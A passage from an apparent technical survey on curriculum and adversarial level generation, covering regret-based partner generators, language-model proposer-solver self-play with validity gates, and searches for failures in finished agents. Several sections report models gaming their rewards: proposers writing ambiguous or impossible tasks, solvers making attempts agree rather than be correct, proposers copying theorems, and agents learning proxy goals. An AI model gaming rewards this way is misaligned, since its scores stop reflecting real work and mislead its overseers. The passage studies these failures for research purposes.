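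An ideal teammate earns 5 with either partner. The agent earns 0 with the steady partner and −1 with the saboteur, so its regret is 5 with the first and 6 with the second. The generator therefore selects the saboteur, and no value of $\lambda$ changes this because both partners have the same best return. But the saboteur is much worse for learning. After the agent's first wrong choice, it could still earn 4 with the steady partner by switching to heads, while no later choice helps with the saboteur.

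ROTATE therefore measures both regret and the best achievable return from situations throughout the game, including those that arise only when the partner plays with the current agent. In the example, adding the average regret in games with the agent to the average in games with the ideal teammate still gives the saboteur a slightly higher total, 6.8 compared with 6 for the steady partner. But the saboteur's best achievable return in games with the agent averages 2, compared with 3 for the steady partner. ROTATE's generator would favor the steady partner if the weight on that return exceeded 0.8. These figures ignore discounting and count every visited situation equally.

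The paper proves a similar lower bound for this version, but the bound applies to an average, so a generated partner could still be hopeless in rare situations.

Wang et al. define sabotage as a property of the generator's reward, because the partner's behaviour alone can be ambiguous. They describe a robot cook that shuts down whenever a colleague comes too close. This could be a safety feature, or the robot could have learned it because the shutdown increased regret. The origin of the behaviour doesn't matter to someone testing the colleague. Once the robot has shut down in a narrow kitchen, no colleague could finish the dish, so the colleague can be faulted only for coming too close.

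### ROTATE in kitchens and orchards

ROTATE alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains a new partner from scratch, together with that partner's ideal teammate, while the agent stays frozen. In the second, it adds the partner to a collection and trains the agent with partners drawn from it with equal probability. Always choosing the partner with the highest regret could cause stagnation. For example, if two players must pick up different objects at the same moment, no agent can do well both with a partner who always takes the first object and with one who always takes the second. The agent has the same problem at the fork with the hidden goal, except that there it is uncertain about the layout instead of the partner.

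The researchers tested ROTATE on six two-player tasks. One involved collecting apples on a grid, and the other five involved preparing dishes in different kitchens from the game Overcooked. For each task, they tested the agent with 9 to 13 competent partners it had not encountered in training. Averaged over six training runs per method, with equal numbers of simulated steps, ROTATE scored highest on five of the six tasks.

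The exception was a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone. A lowest-return adversary did best there, since even a hostile partner can't stop the agent from finishing dishes. The same adversary did worst in the apple task and in a kitchen where the cooks depend on each other. A version of PAIRED that generated partners also did comparatively badly, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to measuring regret only from the start of the game.

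They also checked directly for sabotage in the five-step game, which has 341 possible situations before it ends. Partners trained on regret from the start chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of these situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

Training with more cooperative partners was not always better. In one kitchen, the agent did best with new partners after training with moderate weights on the best achievable return, while in the apple task higher weights kept helping. All the test partners were competent by design, so the scores don't measure how the agents would cope with a partner who obstructs the work.

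### How many agents

These experiments involve few agents. MAESTRO covers two players, and at the listed storage intervals, training would save only about five past opponents in LaserTag and eleven in racing. ROTATE's main results are for pairs, although Wang and colleagues report that it also matched or beat the other methods in additional tests with larger teams. Rutherford and colleagues trained four robots together and tested up to ten. Their overall score for the hand-designed maps combines the ten-robot case with smaller groups, so it doesn't show how well the method works for ten.

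The cooperative experiments also changed only part of the level. ROTATE generated new partners for kitchens with fixed layouts, while the robot experiment generated new maps for robots that always trained with each other's current versions. Only MAESTRO searched over layouts and co-players together, in competitive games.

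## Language-model generators rewarded for difficulty

A language model can write a complete task, such as the code for a maze, or a request to book a flight together with the tool call that counts as correct. Some systems reward the task-writing model for difficulty, measured by how often a second model, or the same model in a second role, solves its tasks. Papers often call these two roles the proposer and the solver.

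Written tasks can be impossible in more ways than mazes can. The reference answer may be wrong, the instructions may leave out a fact the solver needs, or the code may crash. Many systems therefore have a validity gate, a check that a task must pass before it enters training.

### What an impossible task earns

Let $s$ be the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. One common reward for the proposer is the solver's failure rate, $1-s$. Another peaks when the solver succeeds about half the time. For example, *Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses $1 - 2\,|s - \tfrac{1}{2}|$.

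| Task | $s$ | Failure-rate reward | Middling reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Valid, but never solved so far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The failure-rate reward is highest for an impossible task, as is the reward of the lowest-return adversary in the maze, so it needs an outside check that each task is possible. The middling reward is zero for an impossible task but, like learnability, it is also zero for a valid task the solver never solves, and it is high for a task decided by chance.

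Rewarding tasks that the solver gets right about half the time can also encourage badly written ones. Suppose a question has two reasonable answers and the proposer's reference accepts only one. A capable solver picks the accepted answer about half the time, so the flawed question earns the full reward. Huang and colleagues multiply their reward by 1 if a task passes a validity check and by 0 if it fails, because they found that proposers otherwise tend to create artificial difficulty in this way.

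### COvolve: environments and policies as code

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use the failure-rate reward in a game between two kinds of program. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both the environments and the policies in Python. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes several modified versions of the current policy. The system keeps the one that succeeds most often on the newest level.
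2. The system runs every stored policy on every stored level, 100 times per pair, and enters the success rates in a payoff matrix.
3. From this matrix, it computes the mixture of policies with the highest worst-case success rate over all stored levels.
4. The model writes several modified versions of the newest level. The system keeps the one on which the mixture succeeds least often.

If $m_{ij}$ is the success rate of policy $i$ on level $j$, the mixture in step 3 is

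$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p}\,\min_{j}\,\sum_i p_i\, m_{ij}$$

This mixture of policies is the policy player's Nash equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game where one player maximizes the success rate and the other minimizes it. The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each attempt and uses it throughout.

Take two policies and two levels, with invented success rates:

| | Scattered walls | Locked door |
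|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Newer policy | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the agent uses the older policy with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $0.5 + 0.4p$ among the scattered walls and $0.8 - 0.6p$ at the locked door. At the equilibrium, $p = 0.3$, both probabilities are 0.62. The worst case is only 0.5 for the newer policy alone or for an even mixture. Using the equilibrium mixture to improve the worst case can lower the average, which here is 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the newer policy alone.

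Now suppose the model proposes two new levels. On a longer maze, the older policy succeeds 60% of the time and the newer one 10%, so the mixture succeeds $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 25\%$ of the time. On a maze with two doors, the rates are 0% and 50%, so the mixture succeeds 35% of the time. The system keeps the longer maze. But if the model also proposed a sealed maze, the system would keep that instead, because the mixture would score 0 on it. Every other mixture would also score 0 there, so Wald's rule in step 3 would rate good and bad mixtures equally.

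COvolve avoids unsolvable environments only because Sygkounas and colleagues supplied functions that enforce solvability. They acknowledge that unconstrained models can write infeasible environments and suggest minimax regret as a future improvement. In the maze task, the prompt includes path-search functions that the model must use unchanged. These functions account for keys and locked doors, and the environment can redraw a layout up to 1,000 times until one passes. In a second task, a disc moves among rectangular obstacles. The program widens each obstacle by the disc's radius, then searches a grid for a route. If the grid is too coarse, this search could reject a valid level with a very narrow gap.

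The third task, driving in a simulated town, has looser safeguards. The prompt bans large vehicles and unavoidable collisions and requires at least one feasible way to drive. The environment also has a mechanism for clearing traffic jams. Unlike a path search, which finds a route and so proves that a level can be solved, these measures only make impossible levels less likely.

Sygkounas and colleagues compared the equilibrium mixture with the latest policy alone and with an even mixture of all policies. Within a run, the latest policy often got worse on older levels, while the equilibrium mixture maintained its success rate. For the mazes in the main run, however, the latest policy was the best single policy across all levels. The next table shows success on standard test levels, averaged over two runs with 100 attempts each.

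| Test | Latest policy | Even mixture | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Maze with key and door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The equilibrium mixture beat the latest policy only in the driving test, by 0.09, which equals the standard deviation of the latest policy's score across the two runs. The maze tests, which Sygkounas and colleagues describe as much simpler than the generated mazes, were too easy to show a difference between the mixture and the latest policy.

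The generated levels got harder. When the researchers asked the language model to write a policy directly for the hardest level of each task, it failed, so the easier levels leading up to it seem to have helped. The researchers also trained two standard reinforcement-learning agents on three of the generated mazes. One agent succeeded in 68.5% of attempts on the earliest maze, but neither solved the two later ones. The best maze policy, by contrast, is a program that searches the full map for a route and plans again after every step. Since it has access to all the information the path check uses, a maze it fails to solve probably exposes a programming error or a step limit that is too tight.

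### GenEnv: aiming for half

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, use a middling reward. They train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. One copy, the simulator, writes tasks such as tool calls and household chores in a text world. The other, the agent, attempts them. In each round of training:

1. The simulator writes a batch of $n$ task variations. Each includes instructions and a way to grade the result, such as a reference answer or a checking program.
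2. The agent attempts the batch and solves $k$ of the $n$ tasks, so its success rate is $\hat p = k/n$.
3. The agent learns from its graded attempts by reinforcement learning.
4. The program discards batches where $\hat p$ is more than 0.1 away from 0.5, then trains the simulator to imitate the remaining batches, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward.
5. The program adds the agent's well-formed attempts to a growing pool of training data.

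The simulator's reward is

$$R_{\text{env}}(\hat p) = \exp\!\big(-\beta\,(\hat p - 0.5)^2\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the reward falls away from 0.5. An impossible batch has $\hat p = 0$ and earns $\exp(-\beta/4)$, which is small but above 0. The paper gives no value for $\beta$. If it were 10, the impossible batch would earn 0.08.

The filter in step 4 probably affects the simulator's training more than the reward does. It removes the impossible batch, so the simulator never learns to imitate it, but nothing penalises the simulator for writing it. Each remaining batch is weighted in proportion to $\exp(R_{\text{env}})$. With $\beta = 10$, a batch at the edge of the permitted range has a reward of 0.90 and one at the centre has a reward of 1, so their weights differ by only about 10%.

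A more serious weakness is that $\hat p$ pools different tasks. If half of a batch is trivial and the other half is impossible, the agent solves 50% and the simulator receives the maximum reward. The checks on the agent's attempts cover only their form, such as whether a tool call runs, so they wouldn't catch a wrong reference answer. However, Guo and colleagues report that completely unsolved tasks became rarer during training, and did so faster than with an untrained simulator, which suggests that the simulator didn't rely heavily on impossible tasks.

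They offer two theoretical arguments for a target success rate of 0.5. Under a simplified model of learning, the average squared size of an update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true success rate on one type of task, so it is largest at $p = 0.5$. But large updates aren't always useful, since a task decided by a coin toss also produces them. They also prove that the reward ranks two types of task correctly if the agent attempts each often enough. For types with true success rates of 50% and 20%, their bound guarantees an error rate below 5% only after about 220 attempts at each. With 64 attempts the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the actual error rate would be much lower.

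The trained agent averaged 53.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the original model and 48.8 for a model ten times as large. The score rose from 14.2 to 54.5 on household chores in the text world, but only from 14.3 to 16.6 on travel planning. These gains include the effect of training on 544 original examples, so they don't isolate the simulator's contribution.

Two other comparisons are more informative. On a validation set for tool calls, an agent trained with GenEnv scored 0.458, against 0.438 for one trained on 1,777 examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, had written in advance. The GenEnv agent also did 12.3% better than one trained with a version whose simulator wrote new tasks each round but never learned from the difficulty reward. Guo and colleagues report no error bars for these results.

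The agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 0.138 and then stayed mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, as intended. By the sixth round, its answers were 49% longer. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of harder tasks, though length measures difficulty only indirectly.

### What happens without a gate

In most of these systems, the reward and the validity check operate together, so it is hard to tell which one keeps training stable. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. One model with 4 billion parameters serves as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts what the function will print. The proposer's reward is $1 - s$, with $s$ measured over eight new attempts.

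Pu and colleagues' gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. Without the gate, every parseable response enters training. They also varied how they graded each role. They graded the solver either against the true output or by how many of its 16 attempts agreed with each other. They measured the proposer's success at causing failures against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

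They repeated the experiment on a deterministic twin task, which uses a small language with two integer variables and 15 operators, such as addition and maximum. The table shows final accuracy on both tasks. Before training, the model scored about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the twin.

| Gate | Proposer graded against | Solver graded by | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
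| Yes | true output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Yes | its own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| No | true output | true output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| No | its own claim | true output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| No | true output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| No | its own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every version learned to predict Python outputs when the gate was used, but ended far below the untrained model when it wasn't. The ungated models also got worse at the related tasks of predicting inputs and writing code.

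Solvers graded against the true output failed because some Python programs have no single true output. A program may print a set whose order changes from run to run, or its result may depend on something outside the function. The solver can't learn to predict such an output, so it fails and the proposer earns a reward close to 1. This reward encourages the proposer to write more of these programs, and they fill the training data. In the twin language, every expression that evaluates gives exactly one integer, so the reference answer is always right, which is part of what the gate is meant to ensure. Solvers in the twin language stayed near their starting accuracy instead of collapsing.

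They didn't clearly improve either, possibly because expressions that fail to evaluate took up some of the training. Each twin score comes from 150 questions and has a standard error of about four percentage points. The difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could easily be chance, and even the gated models' improvement over 0.53 is not far beyond what chance could produce.

Grading by agreement causes a different collapse, which also happened on the twin. If all 16 attempts give the same answer, each earns the full reward, even if the answer is wrong. Without the gate, the solver learned to make its attempts match instead of working out the output. In Python, the gap between its reward and its true accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 updates. With the gate, the gap stayed small, presumably because attempts at a well-defined program agree most easily on the correct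 answer.

Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Without the gate, a solver graded by agreement collapsed faster in Python when the proposer was graded against the true output. They think such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can reach agreement more quickly. On the twin, however, the solver's final score was higher with this kind of proposer (0.38) than with the other (0.18).

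In a further experiment, they let through a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the programs that failed the check. Accuracy was 0.67 at both $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, 0.65 at 0.2, and 0.004 at 0.4. The gap between agreement and true accuracy in training was an earlier warning sign, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The damage also depends on what share of programs fail the check. If four out of five fail, letting through 5% of them makes about 17% of admitted programs invalid, and letting through 40% makes 62% invalid.

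A small leak ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) did almost no harm when it was present from the start of training, but much more when it began late. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 updates, then introduced the leak. Accuracy later fell to 0.42, compared with 0.67 at the same point under the strict gate. Either late leaks are worse or results vary a lot between runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs that could show which.

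Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more for stability than the reward does. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the proposer's reward was always some form of the solver's failure rate, which is highest for exactly the programs the gate removes. A reward that peaks when the solver succeeds about half the time might have prevented some of the collapse, because it would be zero for programs whose output the solver can never predict. Programs that print a random 0 or 1 would still have received the maximum reward.

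The gate also admits some unsuitable programs and rejects some valid ones. A program that prints a random 0 or 1 passes half of all checks because its two outputs happen to match. A program that prints a long cryptographic hash always passes, though a solver that can't run code has almost no chance of predicting the result. The gate rejects valid programs that take more than ten seconds to run, and it can reject programs whose output varies in ways that a better grader would ignore.

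### Other ways to certify a task

A known solution is the most direct evidence that a task is possible. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) get one for software tasks in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* by having the proposer put a bug into working code, so that the original code is a solution. They accept the task if the tests still run and at least one that used to pass now fails. This check rejects real bugs that the existing tests don't detect, but it never rejects a bug because the solver can't fix it, so it is well suited to finding hard cases.

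Mathematics problems come without a known solution, so Wolf and colleagues have two other models answer each problem twice, and they keep a problem only if all four answers agree. This check discards valid problems that are too hard for either model, and it can keep a flawed problem if all four answers contain the same mistake.

Another safeguard is to require at least one success by the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common version of the failure-rate reward that equals $1-s$ if the solver succeeds in some attempts and fails in others, and zero otherwise. An impossible task with a correct grader then gets no reward, and a task solved once in eight attempts gets 0.875. But this version, like learnability, can miss rare successes, so it often gives no reward to a valid task that the solver can solve only occasionally. A success is also weak evidence that a task is valid if the answer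 depends on luck or the reference is wrong.

Huang and colleagues combine structural checks with a test of the solver's answers. Their proposer works from a library of "skills", reusable packages of instructions, examples and checking programs. For tool calls, a task has to follow the required format and pass the skill's own checks. The solver then attempts the task ten times, and its majority answer has to match the proposer's reference. This catches many wrong references, but it also rejects valid tasks on which the solver usually makes the same mistake. If a majority means more than half, the test rejects every task that the solver gets right less than half the time.

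With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.2 to 66.7 on tool-call tests, while self-play without skills reached 64.1. The main ablations changed the skills and the training updates but kept the validity check, so they don't measure how much the check contributed.

A single attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes, so measuring difficulty by repeated attempts is slow. Wolf and colleagues instead train a small classifier to predict difficulty from the internal activations of a frozen language model as it reads the task. They want tasks that the solver gets right one to three times in eight. A separate gate penalises invalid tasks, and the classifier scores the rest. Its balanced accuracy was only 59% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing, but the share of programming puzzles in the target range still rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for one solver. Rewarding the proposer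 based on actual solver attempts reached only 14.0% and used more than twice as many attempts.

The classifier's training examples label every task the solver never solved as bad, so the proposer learns to avoid valid tasks beyond the solver's current ability as well as impossible ones. The proposer also raised its classifier scores by concentrating on one kind of puzzle. About 74% of its puzzles were about sorting and ordering, up from 32%. Using the lower of two classifiers' scores reduced that share slightly, to 69%, but also lowered the share of puzzles in the target range to 17.3%.

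*CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for a task's estimated training value instead of its difficulty. For each task with a verified solution, it calculates how learning that solution would change the solver's parameters. The reward is the cosine of the angle between this change and the direction that would improve the solver on a set of reference problems.

One experiment with programming tasks used 32 mathematics problems as the reference set. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 58.4% on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for the failure-rate reward. A single run in which the proposer received no reward scored 55.0% and 48.0%. Compared with no reward, rewarding difficulty therefore helped a little with coding and apparently not at all with mathematics.

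This reward applies only to tasks that the solver has solved at least once. In programming, that condition excludes some tasks unnecessarily, because running the proposer's code already provides a correct answer from which to calculate the change. The reward also gives a low score to valid hard tasks that teach skills missing from the reference set.

The reward can also encourage the proposer to copy. In a theorem-proving experiment, the program showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof as the reference. By the 75th round, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem, which the solver could prove and which closely matched the reference. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original reduced the copying. However, this correction can give too little reward to a hard theorem that is worded much like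 the original, since a small change, such as a weaker assumption, can turn an easy theorem into a hard one.

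## Testing a finished agent with generated levels

Once training ends, the agent stops changing, so the levels it fails keep the same scores. A program can therefore collect as many of them as the tester's resources allow. It is harder to work out which of these levels reveal a weakness.

### Which failures count

A failure counts against the agent only if the level is valid, meaning it can be solved and its scoring works as intended. A competent agent must also be able to succeed with the same information, which rules out the fork with the hidden goal.

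A test level should also resemble something the agent could meet in use. A robot's tendency to fall on stairs doesn't matter in a warehouse without stairs. The exact level doesn't have to occur, as long as the same problem could make the agent fail in use. For example, if an agent fails in a generated maze because it never turns back from a dead end, it will probably fail in ordinary buildings too, even if none of them looks like the maze.

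### Evidence that a better agent would succeed

The main searches for failures in finished agents date from about 2018 to 2024. Their findings are about the agents of that time, but their methods and mistakes are still relevant.

Failures are most convincing on levels that are clearly easy to solve. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimised the structure of three-dimensional mazes to make trained agents fail. The agents navigated from a first-person view, a task on which agents had recently matched people's average performance. The researchers found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents didn't reach the goal.

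Many of these failures carried over to other agents, even ones with very different network architectures. The agents may therefore have failed because of something they shared, such as the kind of maze they trained on. This is a problem for testers who rely on a second agent to show that a maze can be solved, as PAIRED does, because both agents may fail in a solvable maze where a path search would find the route.

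No path search exists for a game like football, so the tester has to use other agents. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes MADRID, the testing method in Samvelyan's thesis. Its target was TiZero, an agent that had learned to play 11-a-side football in a video game, with each player acting on its own. A level is a situation on the pitch, and MADRID searches for situations that TiZero handles badly:

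1. The program divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball. It keeps a separate set of cells for each of several reference policies, which are other ways of playing the game.
2. It picks a stored situation and changes it slightly.
3. It estimates regret as the amount by which the reference policy outperforms TiZero in the new situation.
4. It stores the new situation if this regret is higher than that of the one already in the cell.

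The cells keep the archive from filling with copies of one failure, which can happen in ACCEL's buffer. Over three runs, MADRID revealed that TiZero was poor at finishing attacks and made mistakes with the offside rule. These diagnoses are useful because each describes a kind of mistake that TiZero could make in many situations.

If a reference policy does better than TiZero, then TiZero could have done better, unless the difference was luck. If none does, that is little evidence that TiZero played well, because the reference policies may all share its weakness. At least one of them, labelled TiZero-048, was apparently another version of TiZero. Repeated small changes can also produce a situation that would never arise in a match, so a tester would need to check whether the same mistake happens in normal play.

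### From finding failures to estimating their frequency

Random testing measures how often an agent fails, which a search for failures doesn't, but it can take far too long. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester would need more than 300,000 random attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more attempts than the humanoid's entire training took.

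Uesato and colleagues speed up the search by learning from weaker versions of the same agent:

1. During training, the program records each starting condition, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure. Early versions of the agent fail often, so the network has many examples.
3. To test the finished agent, the program draws a batch of random starting conditions and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
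4. It repeats step 3 with new batches until the agent fails.

They tried this on the humanoid, which had to stay standing after starting in a random pose, and on a simulated car, which had to avoid hitting the walls of a random track. The table gives the median over five agents for each task.

| Task | Attempts until failure, random testing | Attempts until failure, with predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
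| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler search reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. It needed a median of about 10,000 attempts to find a failure for the humanoid, but for one of the five agents it found none. That agent had learned to handle those conditions but still had other weaknesses. Saving failed levels from training takes little effort and is often useful, but an agent that passes all of them may still fail elsewhere.

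To turn the search into an estimate of frequency, Uesato and colleagues use importance weights. If level $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and the test program picks it with probability $q(x)$, each failure on it counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ failures. After $n$ attempts, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if attempt $t$ failed and 0 otherwise.

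Suppose 1% of levels in normal use are steep. The agent fails 10% of the steep levels and 0.01% of the others, so its true failure rate is about 0.11%. A test program runs the agent 10,000 times and picks a steep level half the time. On average, the agent fails 500 times on steep levels and 0.5 times on the others, a raw failure rate of about 5%. The weight of a failure is $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ on a steep level and $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$ on any other. The weighted total is $10 + 0.99$, or about 11 failures in 10,000, which matches the true rate of 0.11%.

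Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate comes from making $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)$ times the square root of the probability of failure. The program should therefore test some levels where failure is less likely, as well as those where it is most likely. If two levels are equally common in normal use, and the agent always fails on one but fails only one time in a hundred on the other, the program tests the second level a tenth as often as the first.

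This method needed 750 attempts in driving to have a 95% chance of estimating the true rate within a factor of three, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. It also helped the researchers choose among 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. After 500,000 random attempts, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing couldn't rank them. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable.

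The method assumes that weaker versions of the agent fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. If the predictor gives a low probability to a kind of level that does cause failures, the program rarely tests it and will usually underestimate the failure rate. If the program never tests that kind of level, the weights can't correct the estimate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, and using the estimate from the random tests if they produce at least several failures.

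This search also doesn't check whether another agent could have succeeded. It counts every fall as a failure, even if no controller could have kept the humanoid standing from that pose. The quickest way to find failures is to repeatedly test the level where failure is most likely. If the sealed maze were among the possible levels, a search with a perfect predictor would select it immediately. How quickly a test finds failures is therefore a poor measure of its quality unless all the levels are valid.

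Importance weights also require the probability of picking each level. This is known when the program samples from a fixed distribution, but usually not when it edits levels repeatedly or uses a language model to write them. When the probabilities are unknown, a tester can treat each discovered weakness as a hypothesis. If the agent seems to fail on steep ground, the tester can measure how common steep ground is in normal use and how often the agent fails on a random sample of it. Multiplying the two gives the rate of failures on steep ground, though not the agent's overall failure rate.

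### When the agent learns the wrong goal

An agent can also fail by skilfully doing something other than the intended task. Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese, and the mistake won't show until the cheese is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines whether generators that seek high-regret levels can find the rare levels where pursuing such a proxy differs from pursuing the intended goal.

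Average return is a weak safeguard against learning the proxy goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals require different behavior on a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels, a mouse that always follows the proxy has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. When $\alpha$ is 1%, a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may produce such a mouse.

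Regret gives a stronger guarantee when the agent can see the whole level. One policy can then play every level optimally, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy whose maximum regret is within 0.01 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on every level, however rare. If the agent sees only part of the level, unavoidable regret weakens the guarantee.

The study tested this in three games with fully visible mazes:

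| Game | Ordinary levels | Separating levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere in the maze |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish in the same place | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the second game, reaching the dish ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes for the dish misses the cheese. In the third, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest requires one key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

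The researchers varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared random sampling with robust PLR and ACCEL, using two versions of regret. The exact version used the best possible return on each level, while the estimated version used the highest return the agent had achieved there. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

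With random sampling, the mouse followed the proxy in the corner game and the key game until separating levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, it learned the intended goal with only 1%. The regret-based methods usually trained on separating levels far more often than random sampling did, so the mouse usually learned the intended goal from a smaller share. In the corner game, all of these methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every share above zero, even 0.001%.

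The corner game shows why this works. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0 when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is 20 steps from the start, the best return is about 0.98, and so is the regret. On an ordinary level that the mouse has mastered, regret is close to 0. Even if only one random level in a thousand separates reaching the cheese from reaching the corner, the program can store that level and replay it many times. ACCEL can also make altered copies of it.

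The regret-based methods used extra attempts to score levels, so their runs took roughly twice as long. But training longer wasn't enough for random sampling to match them. In the dish game, random sampling with 1.5 billion steps still did worse on the rarest separating levels than most regret-based methods did with 200 million.

The researchers also checked that the mice were following the proxy and weren't just lost. They scored the same policies on separating levels as if the corner or the dish were the goal. Policies that did badly at reaching the cheese did well on this second score, and they also did well on ordinary levels. A tester who suspects that an agent has learned a particular wrong goal can score it against that goal in the same way.

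The search failed in several cases. Regret-based training worked less well as separating levels became rarer, because the program has to come across one before it can replay it. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. In the key game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. With so few chests, the mouse rarely got a high return by chance, so the program underestimated what was possible on those levels. When the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in one maze, some of the trained mice still did badly with the cheese in certain positions.

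This evidence comes from training, when the mouse was still learning while the program chose its levels. It suggests that regret could also help find these levels when testing a finished agent. With exact regret, finding them should even be a little easier, because a frozen agent can't learn to solve them. Estimated regret could work much worse. If a frozen mouse always walks to the corner, it never reaches cheese elsewhere, so its best return and estimated regret on those levels are both 0. A mouse that is still exploring might reach the cheese by accident. To find this weakness in a finished agent, a tester should get the best return from a path search or from an agent that trained differently.

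The study also assumes that the reward is correct on separating levels. This is easy to ensure in the cheese task, but the designer of a more complicated task may never have considered such unusual levels. An agent might then behave well and still score badly because the reward is wrong.

### How a few broken levels can dominate the failures

Suppose 5% of generated levels are broken, and the agent fails all of them and 2% of the valid levels. Out of 10,000 random levels, it fails 500 broken ones and 190 valid ones, so about 72% of its failures come from broken levels. A better agent that fails only 0.5% of valid levels still fails the same 500 broken ones but only about 48 valid ones, so 91% of its failures come from broken levels.

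In general, if a fraction $b$ of levels are broken and the agent fails a fraction $f$ of valid ones, the share of failures that come from broken levels is

$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)f}$$

| Agent's failure rate on valid levels | 5% of levels broken | 1% broken | 0.1% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 72% | 34% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 67% | 17% |

A generator that was good enough for testing a weak agent can therefore be useless for testing a strong one. Suppose 5% of the generator's levels are broken, and a check removes nine out of ten of those. If the agent fails 0.5% of valid levels, about half of its failures still come from broken levels. To reduce that share to a tenth, no more than about one level in 1,800 could be broken.

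The table assumes random sampling, and a search can make the problem much worse. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, the researchers also tried generators that searched for levels with the lowest return. About 18% of random levels had no path to the cheese, but in these generators' buffers the share averaged around 80% for most mixes of levels. Generators that searched for high regret quickly dropped such levels.

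Tests for language models have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software tasks. In each one, a model has to fix a real problem in existing code, and automated tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. People had written and screened the tasks, so broken tests aren't limited to tasks that a program generates.

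The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because models often failed them. Even if none of the other 362 tasks had flawed tests, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. The difference between 16% and 59% shows how flawed tasks are concentrated among those that models often fail. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. Newly generated tasks can avoid that problem, but they still need correct tests.

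A validity gate for testing has to check that the instructions contain everything the agent needs. It can't require the tested agent to succeed at least once, as some training gates do, because that would discard the levels the agent fails on every attempt, which are the ones a tester most wants to find.

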